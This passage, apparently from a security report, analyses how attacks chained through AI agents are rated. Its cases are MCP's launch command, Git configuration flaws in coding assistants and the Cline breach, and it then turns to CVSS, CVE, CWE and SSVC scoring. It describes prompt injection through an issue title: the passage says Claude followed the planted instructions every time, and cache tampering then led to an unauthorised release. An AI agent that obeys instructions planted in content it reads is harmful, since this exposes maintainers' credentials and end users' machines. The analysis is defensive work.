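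OX argues that Anthropic should fix the kit itself, because one change would protect every product built on it. Otherwise each developer has to discover the danger alone, and many won't. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts that developers are responsible for what they build, but takes the number of successful attacks in OX's tests as proof that they are failing in that responsibility.

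The record supports OX's claim that the same weakness recurs across products. Besides its own findings, OX lists five CVEs that other researchers obtained for single products with the same underlying problem. The Git findings are even stronger evidence of repetition, because seven agents had a flaw that VS Code's makers had fixed years earlier, and Anthropic made the mistake more than once in the same product.

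Even when many products have the same flaw, the shared component isn't necessarily the right place to fix it. All four makers in Plugin4Shell made the same mistake, but only the agent can fix it properly, because the agent installs the code and can compare it with the pinned version. AIR says that marketplaces can't fully fix the problem.

The case for fixing the products also depends on knowing where a value came from. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, considers OX's finding narrower than its headline, since an attacker can run commands only where a product passes untrusted values to the kit. The kit receives a piece of text and has no way to determine whether the owner or a stranger typed it, but the product does, because its developers decided who may open the settings page. The kit also can't simply stop running commands, because that is the only way to start a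 local program.

This argument is even stronger for Git. Its settings can name a program to run because that makes Git faster on large projects, and a programmer who sets this up wants it to work. A coding agent that asks whether the user trusts a folder only has to wait for the answer to know whether to use that folder's settings. A change to a component also protects only against the uses its makers had in mind. Git's maintainers added a safeguard against a related abuse in 2022, but it had no effect when grith, which sells a security product for coding agents, tested it against the new attack.

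Some of OX's proposals for the kit would work much better than others. One is a list of permitted commands. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had such a list, and OX got past it with a program that was on it. This counts against OX's proposal at least as much as it supports flyingpenguin's conclusion that Anthropic can't leave the job to developers. The list permitted programs that people normally use to start MCP servers, and the purpose of those programs is to run other code, so the same list inside the kit would have had the same hole.

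Another proposal is for the kit to start only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance. That would stop a settings page from turning a visitor's text directly into a command, as long as the page couldn't also write the manifest. It would do less against prompt injection that edits the agent's configuration files. OX also wants developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they launch servers with values that can change. The kit would have trouble telling changing values from fixed ones, so Anthropic might have to require the switch for every launch, and many developers would turn it on and forget about it. But they would at least have seen the warning while writing the code, when it is most useful.

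OX's last proposal concerns marketplaces rather than the kit. OX submitted a harmless test server, made to look malicious, to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. GitHub's registry blocked it, so screening is evidently practical.

None of these changes would protect everyone instantly, contrary to what OX suggests. Developers would have to move to the new version of the kit and release their products again, and users would have to install the update. A strict change would also break products that start servers in legitimate ways, so their makers might stay on the old version.

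On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the integrators. A company that lets strangers choose which program its server runs has made a serious mistake whatever the kit does. Anthropic was right that starting a program isn't a flaw in itself, but "secure default" is a poor description of a function that runs whatever it receives. Anthropic also had cheap ways to make the mistake less likely, and it knew by January 2026 that developers were making it. An added sentence in a security policy is a weak response to that. Database makers couldn't tell which text came from visitors either, but with the parameterised query they made the safe way of writing code as easy as the unsafe one. (Whether the law makes a component maker answer for such choices is a separate question.)

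Integrators bear even more of the responsibility for the Git weakness, because they had a working example in VS Code and most of them already had a trust prompt or something like it.

### Severity when one choice becomes many CVEs, or none

Anthropic's kit has no CVE for the launch command. OX's advisory lists CVEs for 12 of the products built on the kit, and OX rates ten of those CVEs critical and two high. (The shorter table in OX's summary gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE by mistake.) A security team whose company runs one of the 12 products therefore gets a warning, but if the company's own programmers built an assistant on the same kit and made the same mistake, a search for known vulnerabilities turns up nothing.

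No single CVSS score would be meaningful for the kit, because the score depends on who can supply the command. If only the computer's owner can, there is no attacker and no loss, so the score is 0. If a product accepts the command from any stranger on the internet, CVSS 3.1 gives 9.8, assuming unchanged scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the stranger first needs an account, the score falls to 8.8. FIRST's rule of scoring the reasonable worst case points to 9.8, but only if passing on strangers' commands is a reasonable way to use the kit, which Anthropic says it isn't.

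The same arithmetic raises doubts about some of OX's severity labels. OX rates the flaw in LiteLLM critical, but an attacker needs an account to exploit it. The flaw is therefore critical, at 9.9, only if exploiting it changes scope, and otherwise it is high. OX's advisory gives no vectors, so readers can't tell whether OX judged that scope changes.

The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of severity. Five of the 17 products in OX's advisory had no CVE. One was LangFlow, another tool for building AI applications. OX rated its flaw critical, and flyingpenguin reports 915 publicly reachable installations. An attacker needed no account, so the flaw was easier to exploit than LiteLLM's, which did get a CVE.

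Whether a coding assistant's flaw received a CVE depended on whether the user had to approve the configuration change. Windsurf received one because prompt injection could change its configuration without any user action. OX found the same path in other assistants, but they asked the user to accept the change first, and their makers didn't regard an accepted change as a vulnerability. A required click would typically lower a CVSS score by one point, but here it meant that no CVE was issued, even though OX says users may accept a change without knowing what it contains. Some assistants handle this step better than others. GitHub Copilot, for example, showed an explicit warning.

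Vendors disclosed the Git flaws just as unevenly. OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex, while neither The Hacker News nor paddo reports one for the two flaws in Claude Code. Counting CVEs would make Codex look like the worst of the seven products, even though OpenAI had fixed its flaws and told its customers about them. Anthropic fixed the startup flaw, but paddo found no mention of the fix in the release notes, so users had no particular reason to update quickly.

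Only the flaw in goose has a published score. It is 7.0 under CVSS version 4.0, the lowest score that counts as high. That rating is sensible for all of the startup flaws, because the attacker's code can reach everything the user can, but only after someone delivers a folder and persuades the user to open it. A malicious document gets a similar score, 7.8, under version 3.1.

Cursor fixed a related flaw quickly, but no severity record appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold told Cursor about the flaw on 20 July 2026 and that Cursor shipped a fix three days later. Cursor then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. Hermes Agent, by contrast, has a CVE but no fix, and its maker has not responded. A deployer who relied on CVEs alone would have known about the unfixed flaw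 in Hermes Agent but would not have learned why updating Cursor mattered.

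## Cline: a chain that was used in a real attack

The chains in the earlier cases come from researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026, however, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and it reached real users. Anyone who installed it also got a second agent, OpenClaw, without asking for it. The attacker probably got in through another agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up to sort incoming bug reports. A researcher had warned them about that agent almost seven weeks before the unauthorised release.

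Cline's users had no say in how that agent was set up, and most of them wouldn't have known it existed. In the calendar dispute, Anthropic could point to choices its users had made, but Cline's users had only installed a program from its official source.

### From a bug report to the release process

Cline's code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an agent to read and respond to new issues. They built it with Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could reach Cline's releases through this agent.

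The title of each issue went directly into the model's prompt, so a stranger could write instructions to the model. Cline also let any GitHub user start the agent and gave it a tool for running commands, which it didn't need for sorting issues. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, Claude followed the planted instructions every time.

On its own, the agent looked fairly harmless. It could read public code and edit issues, but it had no credentials for publishing Cline. The only secret it could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. But GitHub also gave the agent's job access to a cache, where jobs store files to save time, and Cline's nightly release job, which had the publishing credentials, used the same cache. An intruder who controlled the agent could leave altered files there for the release job to run.

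Those credentials were meant for nightly versions, which are automatic builds for people who want to try changes early, but they also worked for ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, not to a single product. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both nightly and ordinary releases of its command-line program. Cline required a maintainer to approve ordinary releases, but the approval step was part of its own release process, so anyone who held the credentials could publish without approval.

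### Six weeks without an answer

The timeline below combines Khan's account, Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), and Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which reconstructs the events from GitHub's public activity records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent that sorts issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the chain through GitHub's private channel and by email |
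| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer, then to the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown GitHub user opens an issue containing instructions for the agent |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest someone has tampered with the cache |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
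| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, by 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right credential |

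Cline had Khan's report for 39 days before it removed the agent, which took half an hour. If the maintainers had acted within the first 26 days, the stranger who opened an issue on 28 January would have had no agent to instruct. Cline later told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable" and that it was changing how it handled security reports. Khan wasn't the first researcher to have this trouble. Embrace The Red's *Cline*, a post on a security research blog, describes flaws reported to the project on 29 May 2025, and no one seemed to be sorting those reports either.

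Khan's article probably didn't teach the attacker the method, because the stranger opened the hostile issue 12 days before the article appeared. Cline had already removed the agent by eight days after disclosure, so Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) can't be literally right that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw then. Whoever published version 2.3.0 used a credential that had almost certainly leaked before Khan went public. Khan was right to publish, because it ended an exposure that four rounds of private messages had failed to end.

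Cline made its second mistake on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong npm credential during the replacement and left the exposed one active. Cline says that it then checked npm's page for managing an organisation's credentials, which showed none active because it didn't list the exposed one. This is a fair excuse for 9 February but a weaker one for 11 February, after the anonymous message had claimed that the credentials still worked. The surest test then was to try the old credential and see whether npm rejected it.

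Cline also told Khan that it had audited every release from 21 December to 9 February and found none that was unauthorised. An audit of releases can't detect a credential that someone has stolen but not yet used. Cline nevertheless concluded in its reply that its users didn't need to do anything, and the attack came six days later.

### What the public evidence leaves open

Nobody has published direct evidence of how the credential left Cline's systems. In its post-mortem, Cline explains how the chain could have exposed its credentials and reports that a third party used one of them. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says it's unclear whether the intruder started there. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the intruder did start there.

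The circumstantial evidence is good. A stranger sent the agent instructions on 28 January, the release job began failing three days later in a way that suggested an attack, and someone then claimed to hold the credentials. But Bargury couldn't recover the program the stranger had tried to make the agent run, because its owner had deleted it. It also isn't certain that the same person opened the issue, sent the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0.

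The motive is just as uncertain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in exchange for rewards. The day before, the account had probed a test project in which the software company New Relic invited such attempts. The harmless payload also fits this theory, but the release itself fits less well, since a bug hunter would normally report a working credential to the company instead of using it to publish software to strangers. Khan denies owning the account, which no longer exists.

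The usual figure of 4,000 victims comes from StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the bad version had approximately 4,000 downloads. Some retellings counted these downloads as installations or computers, including the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which passes on a post by grith.

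The figure is plausible as a count of downloads. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. But one person can download a package several times, automated build systems fetch packages constantly, and security companies download suspicious releases to study them. So the number of affected computers was probably below 4,000, though nobody knows by how much. Some computers were affected, because Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

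OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can use the command line and read the whole disk. Likhith says that installing it secretly is dangerous because it runs a background service that could give an attacker lasting access. But Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, found that the bad release neither installed nor started that service. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions from before 29 January, and the bad release fetched the newest version. On the available evidence, most victims got an unwanted program that sat idle until they removed it.

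### Everyone who could have stopped it

Cline had the most chances to prevent the attack. It could have withheld the command tool from an agent that strangers could start, answered Khan's reports, or revoked the right credential. Any one of these would have prevented the attack if the attacker did come in through the agent. None required new research or another company's help. Cline has since removed the agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and changed how it publishes to npm. It says it is working on a safer design for any future agent of this kind.

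Anthropic was the component maker for the sorting agent. It could defend itself much as it did over MCP's launch command, since Cline had to choose the settings that let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent the command tool. But Anthropic's defense is weaker here because Claude Code Action received both of Cline's settings, whereas the MCP kit can't detect who typed a command. The action could have refused to run with that combination, or at least shown a prominent warning. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* names Anthropic among the developers of the AI system, but the only company responses it lists are from Cline.

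GitHub designed the cache that connected a job open to strangers with a job that held credentials. According to Khan, GitHub's November 2025 change to the cache also made this kind of tampering much easier. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) conceded that too many flaws in such automated jobs are "easy to introduce and hard to detect", and announced safer defaults.

One of those defaults would have broken this chain. GitHub announced it in June in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). If people without write access can start a job, that job can now read the main cache but not change it. A stranger could still have taken over Cline's agent, but could not have used the cache to reach the release job. GitHub later added a setting that lets maintainers limit cache access further for each job. The June change protects even projects whose maintainers have never heard of the problem,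 which is the advantage OX Security wanted from a change to the MCP kit. The change was practical here because GitHub already knows which events an outsider can trigger.

GitHub also owns npm, whose management page didn't list the working credential. npm supports a safer publishing method, in which GitHub's job service proves its identity and gets a short-lived credential for each release. Plate notes that npm "strongly" recommends restricting the older, long-lived credentials once a project has switched, and that Cline apparently hadn't done so. The accounts conflict on when Cline switched. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases used the safer method, whereas Cline lists it among the changes made after the attack. If Likhith is right, Cline no longer needed the stolen credential for its releases and could have deleted it.

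StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes of its release, partly because someone had published it by hand, without the usual proof of origin. npm had the same information and could have held the release until a maintainer confirmed it. In June 2026, GitHub announced that npm would freeze important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. That guards against account takeovers, but someone with a stolen publishing credential can publish without changing the email address or using a recovery code.

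Khan's own test may have given the attacker the idea. Khan tried the attack on a copy of Cline's project to avoid touching the real one, but the copy was public. Bargury found that the hostile issue on 28 January closely resembled Khan's test issues from early January. A private copy would probably have worked as well. Khan had also released a tool that automates the cache tampering, and suspects that the intruder used it. Still, Khan seems much less responsible than Cline. Aikido Security had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, so an attacker could have found Cline's agent without Khan.

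Users could have avoided the bad version by waiting before they installed it. Likhith recommends waiting two days before installing new packages, and this version was available for eight hours. StepSecurity has a commercial interest in such delays because it sells a tool that enforces them, but a two-day wait would have been long enough here. People who wait also get security fixes late, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for trusting an official release.

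The attacker, finally, is the only party who acted without permission. Hostile instructions, a stolen credential and an unauthorised release were all deliberate, and a harmless payload doesn't excuse them. (How far a deliberate wrong by one party relieves the others is a question for the law.)

### Low, or as high as it gets

OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) shows that Cline's advisory for the release has a severity of "low" and no CVSS vector. Bargury objected that the breach was "as high as it gets". Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates the same release critical, although Snyk's article had cited the low rating without disputing it. Snyk has a security partnership with Cline. Plate agrees with Cline on the impact and compares the attack to a prank.

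Much of this disagreement is about what to rate. The attacker certainly held a credential that could send any code to everyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program. The release job also held the credentials for the editor extension, which had passed five million installs across the marketplaces and could update automatically. The anonymous emailer claimed to have a working credential for one of those marketplaces. Cline successfully replaced the marketplace credentials on 9 February, but an intruder may have held them for several days before that.

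GitHub uses the CVSS severity levels in its advisory database, so CVSS 3.1 is a reasonable way to test the label. Suppose that the attacker works over the network, complexity is low, a user has to install the program, and scope changes because the harm moves from Cline's systems to users' computers. The harm that occurred was a small loss of integrity. The harm that could have occurred was a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score also depends on where the analyst takes the attack to begin:

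| Start of the attack | Harm that occurred | Harm that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a free GitHub account (no privileges required) | 4.7, medium | 9.6, critical |
| Someone who already holds the publishing credential (high privileges required) | 3.4, low | 8.4, high |

Only one of the four combinations gives a low score: the one in which the analyst counts only the harm that occurred and treats the stolen credential as something the attacker already had. Cline's advisory fits that combination. It starts with an unauthorised party using a compromised credential and doesn't mention the agent or the cache. Rating only the last link of the chain lowers the score by just 1.2 or 1.3 points here, while leaving out what the attacker could have done lowers it by about five.

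The low rating does suit people who had installed version 2.3.0, because they had little reason to worry by the time Cline published the advisory. Plate told them they didn't need to replace their passwords and keys. Snyk advised replacing any that were accessible on the affected computer, which is more cautious than the evidence requires but does no harm.

During the eight hours, though, nobody could have known the release was harmless without taking it apart. The damage was small because the attacker chose to install an idle program instead of one that steals passwords, not because of any safeguard at Cline or npm. A rating based on the outcome gives Cline credit for the attacker's restraint and gives other projects with a similar agent little reason to check their settings.

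CVSS guidance supports the higher rating, since FIRST tells analysts to score a vulnerability by its reasonable worst case. But the advisory covers an event, the unauthorised release, rather than the vulnerability in Cline's release process. GitHub normally keeps malware and vulnerability records separate, and it explains that malware isn't eligible for the process that gives vulnerabilities a CVE. Snyk lists no CVE for this release. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) shows that GitHub's malware feed also included the release by September.

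Two ratings would have served readers better than one, with the route from a stranger's issue to Cline's users rated critical and the known effects of version 2.3.0 rated low or medium. The current ratings are a misleading guide to priority because sorting Cline's advisories by severity puts the attack that reached real users at the bottom and a flaw in another Cline component near the top. OSV's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026) describes that other flaw, which scored 9.6 for what an attacker could do with it. It has the same vector as the 9.6 score in the table above.

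## CVSS, CVE rules and newer proposals for rating a chain

CVSS allows a rating for a whole attack, and FIRST explains how to produce one in its guides to versions 3.1 and 4.0. Cline's advisory rated only the last link of the attack, and none of the suppliers in the cases described so far published a chain's score alongside the scores of its links.

### How FIRST combines two flaws

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities, but its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* also includes advice on scoring attacks that use several. This advice isn't a formal part of the scoring system. The analyst has to identify the vulnerabilities in the chain and should list each one with its own score, alongside the chain's score. The chain's vector takes its exploitability metrics from the least restrictive vulnerability and its impact metrics from the most damaging one.

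The guide's example has two flaws. Flaw A does serious damage, but the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the computer. Flaw B lets a stranger run code over the network if a user plays some part, but the damage is limited. An attacker who exploits B gets the foothold that A requires, and can then exploit A. The guide gives only the vectors, all with low complexity and unchanged scope, from which the version 3.1 formula produces these scores:

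| Attack | What the attacker needs | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Local access and an ordinary account | High for all three | 1.835 | 5.873 | 7.8, high |
| B alone | Network access and some action by a user | Low for all three | 2.835 | 3.373 | 6.3, medium |
| B, then A | Network access and some action by a user | High for all three | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.8, high |

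The chain scores 1.0 point higher than flaw A and 2.5 points higher than flaw B. A team that fixes only high-rated flaws would repair A and leave B. Repairing A breaks this chain, but outsiders can still get in through B and look for another flaw to use next.

The written rule is looser than FIRST's example. Flaw A needs no user interaction but flaw B does, so an analyst who picked the least restrictive value of every metric would set user interaction to "none" and get a score of 9.8 (critical). The example takes all of B's exploitability metrics together, which makes more sense because the attacker has to start with B and still needs user interaction.

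Even so, the method does not account for how hard the later links are to exploit. If flaw A worked only under rare conditions, the chain would still score 8.8, because the calculation uses none of A's exploitability metrics.

For agents, a bigger problem is that many links have no CVSS vector because they are working as intended. This was true of the Filesystem server that made the Git server more dangerous, the calendar connector, and the tool that ran commands. An analyst can still score the attack as a single event, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but the record can then easily omit the individual links. FIRST lets analysts describe the conditions an attack depends on, or name general types of flaw that often occur together, so the records for the Git server could have warned about any tool that writes files, even without describing the attack.

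FIRST also tells analysts to count only the final damage they are confident an attacker can cause. In one example, a web server reveals its administrator's password to a stranger. The analyst doesn't know whether the stranger can reach a login page, so only the loss of confidentiality counts, and the score is 7.5. If someone who already has an account on the computer gets the same password, they can log in with it, so the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, and the score is 7.8. By this rule, Cyata's first report on the Git server should have been scored for the files the agent could read, but not for code execution, which nobody had shown yet.

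FIRST says analysts should score a library for its reasonable worst-case use, and then score each product that includes it separately. Its example is an image converter in a program that passes it strangers' pictures without checking them. This partly supports OX Security in the dispute over MCP's launch command, because FIRST doesn't assume that developers check their input. But few people would expect a launch function to run strangers' commands in the way they expect an image converter to open strangers' pictures.

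### Where the damage counts in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* repeats the advice on chains with nearly the same example. It also gives examples of where the vulnerable system ends and subsequent systems begin. An attacker who escapes from a virtual machine into its host computer harms both the vulnerable system and a subsequent one. A malicious document that exploits a simple PDF reader to damage the user's other files harms only the vulnerable system, because such a reader has no security authority separate from the operating system's. If an application confines its users to certain folders and a flaw lets someone out, however, the files outside those folders count as a subsequent system.

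The last two cases help in judging the scores for the Git server, where GitHub assigned all the damage to subsequent systems and arrived at medium scores. The flaw that defeated the restriction to one repository resembles the application with confined folders, so GitHub's reading fits. The unchecked creation of repositories is closer to the PDF reader, because the tool that creates them had no stated limit to break. If it were scored like the PDF reader, the flaw would get 8.7 instead of 6.5. An analyst could easily miss that two flaws in the same small program may need different treatment.

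CVSS version 4.0 scores are based on expert comparisons rather than a short formula like the one for version 3.1. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was more severe, and ranked the results with Elo, the method used for chess players. Five of the group's more than 30 members then marked where they thought low, medium, high and critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. A chain gets the same score as a single flaw with the same vector, so the score doesn't reflect how many things had to go wrong.

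FIRST stresses that a base score measures severity, not risk. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* encourages organisations to add information about current threats and their own systems. A company that runs the Git server alongside a tool that writes files could record the greater damage the two make possible in its own score. This is a sensible way to account for a combination that only the deployer can see, but it works only if the deployer knows the combination is dangerous.

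### One identifier, several or none

Scores normally belong to CVEs, so how the CVE Program counts vulnerabilities affects how many ratings a chain gets. Under the program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the main test is whether each vulnerability is "independently fixable". The older *CVE Counting Rules* explain that a bug meets this test if someone could write a fix for it alone, even if the supplier fixes several together. A common sign of separate bugs is that they affect different versions of a product.

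The three flaws in the Git server easily pass this test, so it was right to give them three CVE identifiers. Each was a missing check in a different place, and the maintainers removed the tool for creating repositories before they published the CVEs.

Under a different CVE rule, conditions that depend on each other should count as one vulnerability. The CVE Program gives the example of an integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) that causes a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory). If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, they get one CVE.

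SearchLeak's vulnerabilities are harder to count. Microsoft could have corrected the late cleaning of output without changing the address parameter or Bing's image search, which suggests separate vulnerabilities. But no link in the chain exposed mail without the others, and the rules advise CNAs not to treat a condition without a security impact as a vulnerability. Microsoft's single CVE was therefore defensible. The rules also favour a single identifier when a CNA is unsure whether two problems can be fixed independently. Microsoft could still have listed the links in the record instead of publishing one vague sentence, since CNAs should explain how identifiers and fixes relate where that is useful.

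Some links in a chain probably can't get a CVE. The CVE rules advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. EchoLeak's bypass of the prompt injection classifier seems to fall under this rule, even though the attack depended on the bypass.

The rules also advise against counting a change to the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user makes it and it is well documented or commonly understood. Anthropic could cite this in the calendar dispute, because users had added both tools themselves, but it is hard to argue that they commonly understood what the two could do together. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE so that people can discuss the problem under one name. CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that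 a vulnerability exists, but the rules don't instruct them to accept a finding that none exists.

When many products inherit a weakness, the number of CVEs depends on how they inherit it. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE. If a product is vulnerable because of the way it uses another product's functions or specification, the CNA has to determine whether there is a secure way to use them. If there is, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE; otherwise, one CVE covers them all.

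This rule supports Anthropic's position on MCP's launch command, at least for counting CVEs. A developer can use the command safely by never accepting it from strangers, so the CVEs belong to the products that do accept it, not to Anthropic's kit. OX's list mostly follows that pattern, and the five products without a CVE look like gaps. The rule also suggests that each coding agent with the Git configuration flaw should have had its own CVE, because VS Code had already shown a secure way to use Git. OpenAI's three CVEs for Codex followed the rules more closely than Anthropic's silence about Claude Code did.

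The CVE system has no obvious way to record a chain that spans several companies' products. CNAs must not assign CVEs outside their agreed scope. Those with overlapping scopes should work together on a vulnerability, but the rules don't provide an identifier for the chain itself. Three suppliers might publish three records, one or none, and someone who reads one record may not learn about the others.

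### Two kinds of combination in the weakness catalogue

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake, whereas CVE identifies individual vulnerabilities. CWE has had terms for combinations of weaknesses for years. *Chains and Composites*, a MITRE document, defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next, as with the two overflows. A composite is a vulnerability that needs several weaknesses at the same time, so removing any one of them makes it impossible to exploit.

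By these definitions, most of the attacks on agents are closer to composites. At the travel agency, the assistant's broad permission and the window that fetched pictures both existed before the stranger's email arrived. Some attacks also contain a chain in MITRE's narrower sense. EchoLeak's filter, for example, missed some ways of writing links and so let harmful markup through. MITRE's catalogue includes a similar chain, in which an incomplete list of forbidden inputs leads to cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an outsider's code in a visitor's browser.

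The catalogue names only three chains and four composites. One of the composites, cross-site request forgery, works much like the attacks on agents. A hostile web page gets a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site accepts the request as the visitor's own. MITRE lists "unintended proxy or intermediary" among its components, which would also describe an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. MITRE's longer list of unnamed chains, updated in October 2026, does not mention prompt injection, and its only entry about generative AI concerns badly chosen model settings.

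MITRE acknowledges that combinations of weaknesses are awkward to classify. Two code scanners can correctly report the same chain under different names because each has found a different end of it. A CVE record may list several types of weakness, so a supplier could already use one to show which weaknesses make up a combination, though not how they connect.

### Rating links or rating paths

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum about how AI affects finding vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program (2026), Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that individual vulnerabilities may not show how an attack works, and that CVE information should include exploit paths where they affect real risk. Ray Carney of Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but that organisations deciding whether to fix it first also need to know whether attackers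 are using it and can reach it in their systems.

Participants supported more work on CVE data and procedures but reached no clear consensus on broader changes. Some described at least ten times as many reports as before, including polished reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist and others that ignored a product's threat model. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that reports written with AI can exaggerate severity, particularly when someone simply asks a model for a score. Models may do better if they score each CVSS metric against defined criteria.

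This is the best reason to rate links separately. Almost any bug can look critical if someone imagines the right flaw to combine it with, and AI makes it easy to imagine thousands of such flaws. A rating for one link also applies to something a particular supplier can fix and test. The claim that different analysts will give the same link the same rating is less convincing. Microsoft and NVD disagreed about a single click in SearchLeak, and one database rated the three flaws in the Git server medium while others rated them high or critical.

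But attackers look for a route from the entry point to something valuable, regardless of which link scores highest. A list sorted by individual scores can put every link in that route near the bottom. Fixed thresholds make this worse. FIRST notes that under the payment card industry's security standard, merchants must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A link that scores 3.9 would pass, even if someone had already demonstrated a critical attack that used it.

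A workable compromise is to keep a separate score for each link but use the score of a demonstrated chain when deciding how soon to act. Somebody would have to show that the chain works in a reasonable setup, and the record would have to describe that setup. This would have kept speculation about the Git server out of its scores in June 2025 and raised its priority in July, once Cyata had shown code execution. FIRST already recommends something very close to this, but nobody has a duty to publish the chain's score when the links belong to different companies.

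Sometimes the rating hardly matters. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Cline's maintainers left a vulnerability report unanswered for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable agent in half an hour, so reading the report promptly would have helped them more than any improvement in scoring.

### Decisions and outcomes instead of one number

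Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, replaces the score with a decision. Analysts using CISA's version assess whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, whether its technical impact is partial or total, and how much it could affect essential services and public well-being. A decision tree then assigns one of four levels of urgency, from tracking the problem to acting as soon as possible. CISA used this method to reach its differing judgements of EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

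A deployer can answer SSVC's questions about a whole attack on its own systems, without adding up scores that were not meant to be added. But CISA answers them for one CVE at a time, so it had no reason under this method to ask about the Filesystem server when it assessed the Git server's flaws. SSVC also gives weight to known exploitation. This is reasonable for most flaws, but evidence of exploitation comes late for a chain like Cline's, where one successful attack can reach every user who installs an update.

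OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes another approach in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.5, a draft from 2025, rates an agent on ten features, such as autonomy, use of tools and memory, and gives each 0, 0.5 or 1. It averages their total with the CVSS base score, then multiplies the result by a factor for known exploitation. This takes account of permissions and features that CVSS leaves out. The averaging is odd, though, because an agent's moderate autonomy can lower the score even though it doesn't make the theft of a mailbox less serious. EchoLeak's 9.3, for example, would fall to about 7.2 before the final multiplication in an agent that scored 5 for its features.

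Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems effectively rates the whole chain, because it starts with what the attacker achieves, however many links the attack needed. This avoids most arguments about scope, but Microsoft still has to decide what counts as interaction.

Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reports, increasingly work the same way. Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025 and reserved its highest rewards for "rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data with clear security consequences. The program excludes jailbreaks and other complaints about what a model writes. Paying for outcomes helps keep out hypothetical chains, because the researcher has to demonstrate a working one. It also gives researchers less reason to report a single flaw, or a reason to hold it back until they find the rest of the chain.

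### A score for the whole path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a way to calculate a chain's score from its links. The paper applies the method to a model of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up medical records and calls outside tools. The method is meant for systems still in design, so the numbers come from assumptions about the assistant rather than from attacks on a real one.

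The analysis starts with a tree. At the top is the attacker's goal, such as leaking medical records, and below it are the steps that could lead there. Each step gets a CVSS 3.1 exploitability score but no impact score. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the exploitability metrics from a published CVE that resembles the step, or from a similar kind of flaw if no CVE fits. They then combine the steps:

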